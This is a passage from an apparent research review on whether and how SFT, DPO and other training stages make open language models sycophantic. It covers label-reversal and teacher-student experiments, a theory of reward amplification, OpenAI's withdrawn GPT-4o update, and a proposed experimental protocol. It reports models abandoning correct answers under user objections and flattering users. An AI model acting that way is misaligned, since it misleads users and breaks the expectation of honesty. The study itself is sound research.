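Tests that measure roughly the same thing sometimes agree. Yao and colleagues, Blank and colleagues and *Don't Blame The Preferences* all found that Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers less often after DPO than after SFT. This result is fairly solid because each study used its own set of objections, and although two used MMLU questions, the third used others. In both of the studies that tested OLMo 3, DPO made the model abandon correct answers more often.

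These results don't fit the idea that each further stage of alignment training makes a model more robust. On the opinion test, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 became more sycophantic at every stage. OLMo 2 gave way to bare objections more often with each stage after SFT. On *SycEval*, OLMo 3 did best after SFT, and two further stages made it worse. If we measured alignment sophistication by the number of completed stages, we would conclude that it often increases sycophancy, but we would also conclude from Tülu 3's factual answers that DPO reduces sycophancy.

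### What changes between two checkpoints

Each training stage changes several things at once. Between SFT and DPO, a developer changes the data, the training objective and usually other settings, so comparing the two checkpoints measures the combined effect. Huang and Cai say the same of their 741 checkpoints, where data, objective and duration change together, so they can find where behaviour changes but not which factor caused it.

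The stages also differ in the amount of training. OLMo 3's SFT stage used 2.15 million examples twice, and its DPO stage used 260,000 pairs once. On the opinion test, SFT added more in total (8.0 points, against 2.2 for DPO), but DPO added more per million examples, counting repeats (more than 8 points, against about 2 for SFT). Neither comparison is the right one in general, because the effect of training rarely grows in proportion to the number of examples. We can't tell from the published checkpoints whether a longer DPO stage would have added more than SFT did.

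The stages are also not always a simple sequence. OLMo 3 Instruct starts its SFT from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT for the reasoning version of the model, so the step from base to SFT covers two rounds of training with different aims. SmolLM3's final model is made by averaging the weights of its preference-trained checkpoint and another checkpoint specialised in long texts. Its *SycEval* rate fell from 48% to 43% at this step, although no training took place.

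Each pipeline is also a single training run. The published margins of error reflect how scores might vary with different questions, not how they might vary if a stage were repeated with the examples in a different order. OLMo 3's 3.3-point rise on *SycEval* at DPO is not much larger than the margins on the two scores, which are about 2 points each. Repeating the stage might well give a rise of 6 points or none. The larger changes, such as the 31-point rise on *ELEPHANT* at SFT, are much less likely to be due to chance in a single run.

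The boundary between SFT and preference training is blurred because many SFT datasets contain answers from stronger models that have already been through preference training. An open model that imitates those answers can pick up the stronger models' habits. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that it cannot detect this kind of influence. It did find that a set of human-written replies with human preferences scored lower on the sycophancy direction than either SFT or preference data. However, that comparison is weak evidence about this problem, because the concern is text written by preference-trained models, and human writing also differs from that text in style.

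Another model's preference training can influence a model even earlier, during mid-training. OLMo 3's mid-training data include reasoning written by Google's Gemini and by QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as well as Tülu 3's SFT examples converted to plain text. If a test showed that OLMo 3 became sycophantic during mid-training, before its own preference training began, the behaviour could still come from the preference training of another model.

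## Changing the training and holding the rest fixed

Released checkpoints show when a behaviour changed, but developers change data, methods and settings together. An experimenter can instead take one checkpoint, train two copies with one difference between the runs, and test both. In the earlier notation, this compares F(*b*, *r*) with F(*b*, *r*′), where *b* is the starting checkpoint and the recipes *r* and *r*′ differ in one ingredient.

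A developer's budget can't distort this comparison, because the experimenter decides which copy of the model gets which training recipe. The two copies start out identical, so there is no need to randomize. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference in the results comes from the difference in training. The recipes may still differ in ways the experimenter didn't intend.

### Reversing the preference labels

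Blank and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind on factual sycophancy. They gave 49 checkpoints the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test, found 1,032 that every checkpoint answered correctly, and used 1,000 of those. After each correct answer, the user objects in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again", without naming another answer. They report the share of correct answers that the model then changes, averaged over the 11 objections. Every checkpoint faces the same questions, so differences in the question set can't explain differences in the results. However, the questions are unusually easy, and checkpoints may still differ in how confident they are in their answers.

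After SFT, OLMo 3 7B changed 12% of its correct answers. After DPO it changed 32%, and after RLVR 33%. In 125,000 of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the answer marked as better and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the one marked as worse, a method known as delta learning. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs come from longer conversations.

The researchers retrained from the SFT checkpoint on one large part of the data at a time. The GPT-judged pairs raised the rate to 21%, and the delta learning pairs raised it to 35% according to the paper's text or 38% in its detailed table. When the labels on the delta learning pairs were reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. The two delta learning runs used the same prompts, answers and objective, so the labels caused the gap of at least 34 points.

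With the original labels, the model's accuracy on MMLU rose slightly, from 56% to 58%, so lost knowledge doesn't explain why it gave up more answers. With the reversed labels, accuracy fell to 39%. Some of that drop came from the 21% of replies that contained no readable letter, mostly because the test cut them off after 16 tokens. Among the readable replies, the model was right about half the time, compared with 57% for the SFT checkpoint. Reversing the labels therefore made the model worse at answering questions as well as less willing to change its answers.

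### Fifteen more students

A model that writes answers for another model's training is a teacher, and the model that learns from them is a student. Blank and colleagues generated new answers to the delta learning prompts with nine teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, always pairing teachers from the same family. They trained 15 new students, including the one with reversed labels, and tried to predict each student's rate from

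ln(*s*_C / *s*_R),

where *s*_C is the rate at which the teacher of the better answers abandons correct answers under the same objections, and *s*_R is the rate for the teacher of the worse answers.

The formula comes from how DPO works. DPO implicitly gives each answer a reward, which is higher the more the trained model favours that answer compared with the starting checkpoint. If one teacher wrote all the better answers and another all the worse ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the first teacher would write the answer and the probability that the second would. Anything typical of the first teacher and untypical of the second then earns a reward, whatever it is about.

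Qwen3-32B gives way to 13.6% of the objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, so the implied reward for giving way is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1. Reversing the labels makes it −3.1. Applying the formula this way is speculative, because the training data contain almost no exchanges in which a user disputes a correct answer, so the student would have to learn the tendency from answers about other things.

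The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' rates. This is a correlation across models, as in PARROT, but here the experimenters assigned the suspected cause. Every student started from the same checkpoint and saw the same prompts, so differences in budget, base model or release date can't explain the pattern. Apart from chance variation in training, the students differed because they had different teachers.

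### Sycophantic teachers or capable teachers?

It is less clear which property of the teachers matters. In most of these pairs, the more sycophantic teacher is also larger and more capable, so reversing the labels reverses both differences. The next table shows eight of the students, with the log-ratio and the gap in MMLU accuracy calculated from the published figures. All eight started from the same SFT checkpoint, which had a rate of 12.5%.

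| Teacher of the better answers | Teacher of the worse answers | Log-ratio of sycophancy | Accuracy gap (points) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.1 | 38 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 0.9 | 3 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 12 | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 9 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | −9 | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | −0.5 | 16 | 11.9% |
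| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | −16 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | −3.1 | −38 | 0.6% |

The two pairs of teachers in which the larger model is less sycophantic are useful because they separate capability from sycophancy, but their results conflict. Qwen3-14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so a student that learned its teachers' sycophancy should have become slightly firmer when the 14B model wrote the better answers. Instead, its rate doubled, and when the labels were reversed the rate halved, so these students followed capability. With OLMo 2, the students followed sycophancy. The smaller teacher is much more sycophantic (46% against 27%), and the student's rate rose when that teacher wrote the better answers but barely moved when the larger one did.

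Across all 16 students trained on a single pair of teachers, including the one with the original pair, the accuracy gap predicts a student's rate about as well as the log-ratio does, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.77. The two predictors correlate at 0.85, so it is hard to separate their effects with these data. Much of the fit also depends on one extreme teacher, Qwen3-0.6B. Without the six students that learned from it, R² falls to 0.18 for the log-ratio and 0.41 for the accuracy gap. The remaining ten students are too few to show that capability is the better explanation, and their results don't show that sycophancy is what passes from teacher to student.

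Capability could plausibly matter. A student that learns to prefer a stronger model's answers may learn to follow instructions more closely, and several of the objections are instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately." Qwen3-0.6B switches in 59% of cases when the user names a wrong answer, so its very low rate may also have little to do with keeping correct answers. It may repeat its answer when it has no other to copy. A direct test would need two equally capable teachers that differ only in how readily they give way.

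### Objections that name a wrong answer

The researchers also tried six objections that name a wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?" OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint already switched 97.5% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase, and the DPO checkpoint switched 96.7% of the time. The student trained on reversed labels switched 82% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the other objections, so its low rate does not extend to objections that name a wrong answer.

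Tülu 3 has more room to change in either direction. Blank and colleagues trained its SFT checkpoint with DPO on two replacement sets of preference data. One used Tülu 3's prompts with new answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the other was OLMo 3's full preference dataset.

| Tülu 3 8B checkpoint | Changed answers, objection names none | Changed answers, objection names a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
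| SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Official DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| DPO on Tülu 3's prompts with Qwen3 answers | 27.0% | 59.7% |
| DPO on OLMo 3's preference data | 28.6% | 60.8% |

The first column shows the same result for Tülu 3 as for OLMo 3. The official preference data made Tülu 3 slightly less sycophantic than the SFT checkpoint, while both replacements more than doubled the checkpoint's rate. The effect of preference training therefore depends on its data, which helps explain why *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that it raised sycophancy in some pipelines and not in others. The paper describes training settings only for OLMo 3, so the official Tülu 3 checkpoint may also differ in its settings.

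In the second column, however, the same replacements lowered the rate by 11 or 12 points, about as much as the official data did. Blank and colleagues say that the choice of objections doesn't affect their findings because the ranking of models stayed mostly the same, but the ranking did change for Tülu 3. Its SFT checkpoint is firmer than the two retrained models on one kind of objection and less firm on the other. Their experiment shows that delta learning data make a model give up correct answers when a user objects without offering an alternative, but not that the data make it more deferential in general.

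### Contrast, not imitation

Imitation alone can't explain how much more sycophantic the student is than its teacher. The student trained on the original pairs changes 38% of its correct answers, while Qwen3-32B, the teacher whose answers it learned to prefer, changes 13.6%. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, so it can make a student much more sycophantic than its teacher.

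Blank and colleagues tested this by changing the objective. SFT on OLMo 3's better answers alone raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other objectives that use both better and worse answers produced rates between 32% and 45%. One of them, APO-Down, left nearly half of the model's replies to the objections unreadable, so its figure means little. The SFT run also used five times DPO's learning rate, so the objective wasn't the only difference. This seems unlikely to explain SFT's smaller effect, since a higher learning rate usually changes a model more.

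The data contain no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations have several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In those 11, both answers do what the user asks and differ only in quality.

Attempts to find subtler examples failed too. The researchers measured how the model's activations changed between SFT and DPO, ranked the training pairs by how strongly they pointed in the direction of that change, and removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked ones. Sycophancy didn't fall, although the same method had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63% in earlier work. Another method ranked pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Compared with training on 25,000 random pairs, training on the top 25,000 raised the sycophancy rate by less than three additional points.

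The amount of data mattered more than the selection. Random subsets of the delta learning pairs gave rates of 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000, 31% with 75,000 and 33% with 100,000. Blank and colleagues infer that one could discard over 70% of OLMo 3's preference data without reducing its sycophancy. That holds only if the remaining 75,000 pairs all come from delta learning. Randomly cutting the whole dataset to that size would leave about half as many delta learning pairs, along with GPT-judged pairs that have a weaker effect.

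They recommend taking both answers in a pair from models with similar levels of sycophancy. In practice, this means having a judge choose from a large pool of models. The GPT-judged pairs did less harm than delta learning but still raised OLMo 3's rate by nine points, so the recommendation would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

In their theory of RLHF, Shapira and colleagues work out when training against a reward makes a model more sycophantic. For a prompt containing a false claim, let *p* be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. As before, idealised training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(β*r*), for a reward *r* and optimization strength β. The rate of agreement then changes by

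*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) over the starting model's agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and *Z* is the average over all of them. Since *Z* is positive, agreement rises exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest where the model is undecided, so the reward has most influence there.

When optimization is weak, the condition for agreement to rise is that agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the best answers and can reverse this result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 3. The average reward is then 1 for agreeing answers and 0.3 for corrections. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, training with β = 0.5 raises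 that to 23%, but training with β = 2 lowers it to 4%, because most answers are now corrections with a reward of 3. Even when the reward stays fixed, we therefore can't predict whether more preference training will raise or lower agreement.

The theory also shows how the learned reward depends on the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer in such pairs. The reward can therefore favour correction even when people choose agreement more than half the time. If they choose the agreeing answer with a probability of 60% in nine pairs out of ten but 1% in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds is still slightly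 below zero, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and found that the agreeing ones scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled *N* answers to each prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports a causal claim about optimization, because its strength changed while the model and the reward stayed the same.

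The evidence that the reward favours agreement itself is weaker. Different system prompts produced the agreeing and correcting answers, so the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging style. The measured share could also differ for the larger, private reward models that companies use.

Not all human preference data contain the bias that the theory assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three such datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, but in all three the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An assistant trained on Chatbot Arena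 might therefore learn to flatter such users, while one trained on Community Alignment might learn to correct them, but the study didn't train models on these data to test this.

The labels in OLMo 3's preference data mostly favour correcting the user's false claims over endorsing them. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge every pair without seeing the labels. When exactly one answer endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was marked as better only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the claim was true. Training on these labels still more than doubled the rate at which the model abandons correct answers, so biased annotators can't explain this case. The amplification part of the theory may still apply if DPO's implied reward favours giving way to the user for another reason, such as a general preference for the stronger teacher's habits.

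### Training meant to reduce sycophancy

Researchers began changing the training on purpose in 2023. Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against a preference model and found that some forms of sycophancy grew. Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on simple synthetic examples. In 2024 Papadatos and Freedman also reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward used to select among sampled answers.

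Shapira and colleagues derive how large such a penalty should be. It is ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)/β when that is positive and zero otherwise. A penalty of this size prevents agreement from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example above with β = 0.5, it would be about 0.4. They haven't tried it in training. Using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement, and the developer would also have to know which of the users' claims are false.

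Changing the wording of an automated judge's instructions is more practical, because developers now often use language models to score answers in training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with 20 pairs of scoring rubrics. One rubric in each pair emphasised a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony, and the other emphasised its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views".

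After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of the test messages on average, and their counterparts with 36.9%. Training with a neutral judge gave 37.9%. The first group had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The rubric for supportiveness had the largest effect, six points.

These runs give good evidence that a rubric's wording can cause sycophancy, since the rest of the training was the same. But the average effect is small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

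Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) tested two versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One takes the model's answer to the prompt without the cue and trains the model to give that answer when the cue is present. The other trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts. Both versions reduced sycophancy equally well, but the first made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

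Because the target answers come from the model itself, this method avoids teaching it the weaker abilities or outdated rules of an older model. But the model's answer to the plain prompt can be wrong, and training would then teach it to keep that answer. The developer also has to decide which cues are irrelevant. Including too many could make the model less likely to change its answer when it should, as training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure did in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*.

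OpenAI also trained GPT-5 against sycophancy directly. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This probably contributed to GPT-5's low follow rate in PARROT, but isolating its effect would require comparing GPT-5 with a copy trained without that reward.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

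In April 2025, a change in training made OpenAI's GPT-4o visibly more sycophantic. This was a natural experiment, a change not made for research that still allows a comparison. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

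The behaviour appeared with the update, and the version that OpenAI restored was more balanced. OpenAI served both versions to the same users within days, so this is good evidence that the update caused the problem. But any improvement on the night of 27 April could have come from the new system prompt, since OpenAI hadn't yet restored the old weights. OpenAI gives no before-and-after rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

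It is much harder to say which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account is more cautious, saying that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed when combined with the others, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

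Shapira and colleagues' condition shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer 1 point less than a candid one, and each of two new signals gives the flattering answer 0.6 points more. With either new signal alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.4 points lower. With both, it scores 0.2 points higher, so training favours it. Testing each change separately would miss this. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

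Outside evidence makes memory a plausible contributor. OpenAI says memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the experiment changed the prompt and used synthetic profiles, so it doesn't show what memory did in the April update.

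OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy. A small number of users had tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts those ratings.

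## Designing an experiment that could isolate the cause

A research group can avoid the ambiguity of the GPT-4o update by using small open models, varying each part of the training separately, and repeating the runs often enough to tell an effect from chance. The protocol below takes about 160 training runs, most of which need little compute.

### The ingredients and the effect to estimate

Nobody can assign "alignment sophistication" to a model, but an experimenter can assign particular ingredients of training. These four are good candidates:

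| Ingredient | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|
| Teachers' sycophancy | Whether the more or the less sycophantic of two equally capable teachers writes the better answers |
| Objective | SFT on the better answers alone, or DPO on better and worse answers |
| Justified disagreement | Whether the data include conversations in which the assistant keeps a correct answer under pressure and accepts valid corrections |
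| Amount of training | 10,000, 30,000 or 100,000 examples |

The disagreement examples need valid corrections as well as false claims, or the model may learn never to change its answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* could not rule out hidden influence from other models, so the experimenters should also generate every answer themselves, using teacher models they have tested.

Extend the earlier notation for the flip rate to F(*b*, *r*, *s*), where *s* is the random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples and other chance details of a run. The effect of an ingredient on base model *b* is the average, over many seeds, of

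F(*b*, *r*₁, *s*) − F(*b*, *r*₀, *s*),

where *r*₁ contains the ingredient and *r*₀ has something neutral in its place.

This effect may differ between base models, so the experiment needs at least two, such as OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that, when Mistral and Qwen3 models went through the same post-training, more SFT examples raised Mistral's final mathematics score but left Qwen3's unchanged. In another experiment, a Llama 3 model's scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in its scores after reinforcement learning. An ingredient that looks effective after SFT may therefore make little difference to the finished assistant, so the group should also test its models after the last stage.

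### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Before the first run, the group should publish its outcome measures, analysis plan and number of runs. The primary outcome could be the flip rate after an objection that names no answer, and the secondary outcome could be the flip rate after a named wrong answer. Both matter because the same training data moved Tülu 3 in opposite directions on these two tests.

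The questions should be ones that the starting checkpoint reliably answers correctly. Choosing them after training would let the ingredient influence the selection. For example, if an ingredient made a model forget the answers it was least sure of, only the more certain ones would remain, and its flip rate would look better. Measuring the share of all the chosen questions that each model answers correctly after the objection avoids this problem.

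*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to prefer one group's survey answers. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the effect of the training data too, so the models had partly learned which option numbers to pick. A sycophancy experiment should therefore shuffle the options and use some answer labels that never appeared in training.

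For free-text replies, *From Preference Data to Personalization* provides 3,298 test messages and a grader that distinguishes unwarranted agreement from unwarranted disagreement. The grader matched the majority of human raters on 92% of 299 replies. If its errors are equally likely in both directions, it shrinks every difference between two arms by about 16%, so a true difference of 5 points would appear as 4.2.

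The plan must also cover replies with no readable answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The share of replies without the requested answer line was 10%, 41% and 3%. They had also predicted in writing that carefully selected training examples would beat random ones by more than 2 points, but the difference was half a point. Without a written prediction, such a difference is easy to present as a small success.

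### Eight recipes and a placebo

If the amount of training is fixed and each of the other three ingredients has two options, there are eight possible recipes. Training each recipe with three seeds on two base models takes 48 runs. On each base model, the effect of an ingredient is the average result of the 12 runs with it minus the average of the 12 without it. Testing the ingredients one at a time, with 12 runs per ingredient and 12 for a shared control on each base model, would take twice as many runs.

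This factorial design can also show whether the effect of one ingredient depends on another, for example whether sycophantic teachers matter under DPO but not under SFT. The difference between two such effects has twice the standard error of a single effect, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many runs. The core experiment can therefore detect only large differences.

The starting checkpoint is a poor control because it has had less training than the other models, and further training can change how a model formats its answers or follows instructions, whatever the data contain. A placebo arm gets the same number of examples and training steps, but with neutral data. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used a placebo arm with DPO, training two models on 1,000 pairs meant to reduce sycophancy and comparing them with versions trained on neutral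 pairs. The treatment cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. Pandey used the placebo to check whether the models' internal signal for false statements had changed, and decided in advance how small a difference would count as no change.

A stricter placebo for DPO uses the same pairs as the treatment but decides by coin toss which answer to mark as better. The two runs then use identical texts and differ only in whether the labels consistently favor one kind of answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same idea in reinforcement learning. Real rewards reduced the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it unchanged.

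SFT and DPO are harder to equalize. DPO trains on two answers per prompt, so the same number of prompts gives it roughly twice as much text. One solution is to include two SFT versions, one trained for a single pass over the examples and the other for two. If DPO has a larger effect than both, the amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference. The learning rate for each objective should come from a small pilot that doesn't measure sycophancy.

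The full plan looks like this:

| Part of the experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| Eight recipes × two base models × three seeds | 48 |
| Placebo under SFT and DPO × two base models × six seeds | 24 |
| Teachers that differ only in capability, labels both ways × two base models × ten seeds | 40 |
| Two smaller amounts of data, labels both ways × two base models × three seeds | 24 |
| Two stage orders × one base model × ten seeds | 20 |
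| Total | 156 |

### Separating sycophantic teachers from capable ones

Most of the teacher pairs that Blank and colleagues used mix sycophancy with capability, but their measurements of individual teachers suggest better pairs:

| Teachers | MMLU accuracy | Correct answers abandoned | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B | 64% and 67% | 45% and 7% | Sycophancy |
| OLMo 3 7B after DPO and after SFT | 58% and 56% | 32% and 12% | Sycophancy |
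| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 58% and 38% | 26% and 24% | Capability |

If sycophancy passes from teacher to student, swapping the labels should change the student a lot for the top two pairs and very little for the Llama 3.2 pair. If the student instead becomes sycophantic by learning to prefer the more capable teacher's answers, the pattern should be the opposite. Blank and colleagues trained one student with the 3B model's answers marked as better than the 1B model's, and its sycophancy rate rose from 12% to 22%. This supports the capability explanation, but it is a single run, and they did not try the reversed labels.

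The Llama and Qwen pair is a weak test because sycophancy varies with model family in the study. All four Qwen3 teachers abandon fewer than 14% of their correct answers, while all the Llama and OLMo 2 teachers abandon at least 24%. A student might therefore respond to some other difference between the families, such as writing style. The two OLMo 3 checkpoints share a base model, but DPO changed more than their sycophancy. The best pair would be two copies of one model, one trained to abandon correct answers under pressure and the other to keep them, whose ordinary answers are similar in accuracy, length and style.

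The effect under SFT may be small. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had models with opposite political, religious or educational leanings answer ordinary questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They then trained smaller models on those answers. The teachers' agreement with one group's opinions differed by 63 points on average, and the students' by only 1.5 to 5.6. The leanings did pass through neutral data, but a similar effect on sycophancy might be too small for this design to detect.

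### Doses and stage order

If an ingredient causes sycophancy, more of it should usually have a larger effect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. They varied the strength of the training by changing the number of steps, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and flipping 25% or 45% of the preference labels.

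Flipping labels is the cleanest of these because it changes neither the texts nor the number of steps. Flipping 50% of them makes the labels random, as in the coin-toss placebo. If the effect is strong with no flipped labels, weaker at 25% and absent at 50%, it must come from the direction of the preferences. Reducing the number of examples answers the more practical question of how much data a developer can use safely.

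Liu and colleagues provide the best precedent for varying the order of training stages. They started from three base models and compared five paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

For each path they made 11 versions of the data, in which the share of answers from one demographic group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Models usually ended up more one-sided than their data. This exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO, and much stronger when the order was reversed. This comparison is especially informative because both paths contain the same stages, whereas a three-stage path also differs from a two-stage path in its total amount of training.

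Early training also affected how models responded to pressure later. When the prompt attributed the opposing group's answer to some source, models whose first SFT stage had used balanced data switched to that answer 9% to 24% of the time, depending on the base model. Models with a clear leaning after that stage switched 1% to 9% of the time. The answers are opinions, so switching isn't a factual error, but the result suggests that the same preference training could have different effects after different SFT data.

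A sycophancy experiment should therefore vary the data in both stages, combining SFT answers from firm or sycophantic teachers with preference pairs that favour firm or sycophantic answers. This would also show whether either stage alone produces the full effect, which released checkpoints can't show. The 20 planned runs test only the order of DPO and reinforcement learning. Crossing the SFT and preference data would need another 40 runs on one base model, ten for each of the four combinations.

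### Why more questions cannot replace more runs

The training run is the unit of analysis because the experimenter assigns ingredients to runs. Suppose runs of the same recipe have true flip rates of about 30%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Testing one run on 1,000 questions adds a sampling error of about 1.4 points, for a combined standard deviation of 4.3. Using 100,000 questions lowers this only to 4.0. Averaging four runs, each tested on 1,000 new questions, lowers it to 2.1.

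The margins of error in Blank and colleagues' results are at most about 1 point for most students, but they cover only the choice of questions, not variation between runs, because each student is a single run. If runs had a standard deviation of 4 points, two students would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gaps between original and reversed labels on the Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B pairs are well above 11 points, but the two students of the OLMo 2 teachers, at 12% and 18%, differ by only 6.

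For a standard deviation σ and an effect Δ, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) σ/Δ]².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ = 4 and Δ = 5, *n* is 10. The formula slightly underestimates the *n* needed when samples are this small, so 11 or 12 is safer. The core experiment has 12.

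The assumed σ of 4 points matters because doubling σ quadruples the number of runs needed. Published measurements vary widely. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports very stable accuracy over three runs of each setting. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. This 9-point range, the most extreme among groups of five runs, suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The next table applies the formula to these results and two others.

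| Source | Measure | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm for a 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* | Accuracy on knowledge, mathematics and coding | 0.3 to 0.8 points | Formula gives less than 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Agreement with one political party's answers | 1.2 to 7.6 points | 1 to 37 |
| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Harmfulness, most extreme case | about 3.9 points | 10 |
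| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Accuracy on Greek reasoning questions | 4.4 points | 13 |

The assumption of 4 points is therefore plausible, but none of these measures is a flip rate. Behaviour may also vary more than knowledge does. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for cognitive biases varied more across three seeds than MMLU scores did, although averaging over the seeds gave a stable pattern.

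Three runs are also too few to measure the variation between runs reliably. Kirouane and Petrocheilos' standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7, so an experiment could need anywhere from 4 to about 480 runs per arm. The core experiment would estimate the variation much more precisely by pooling it within the 16 combinations of recipe and base model. If the pooled estimate were 4 points, the interval would be about 3.2 to 5.3. The group can decide beforehand to add runs if the estimate is too high.

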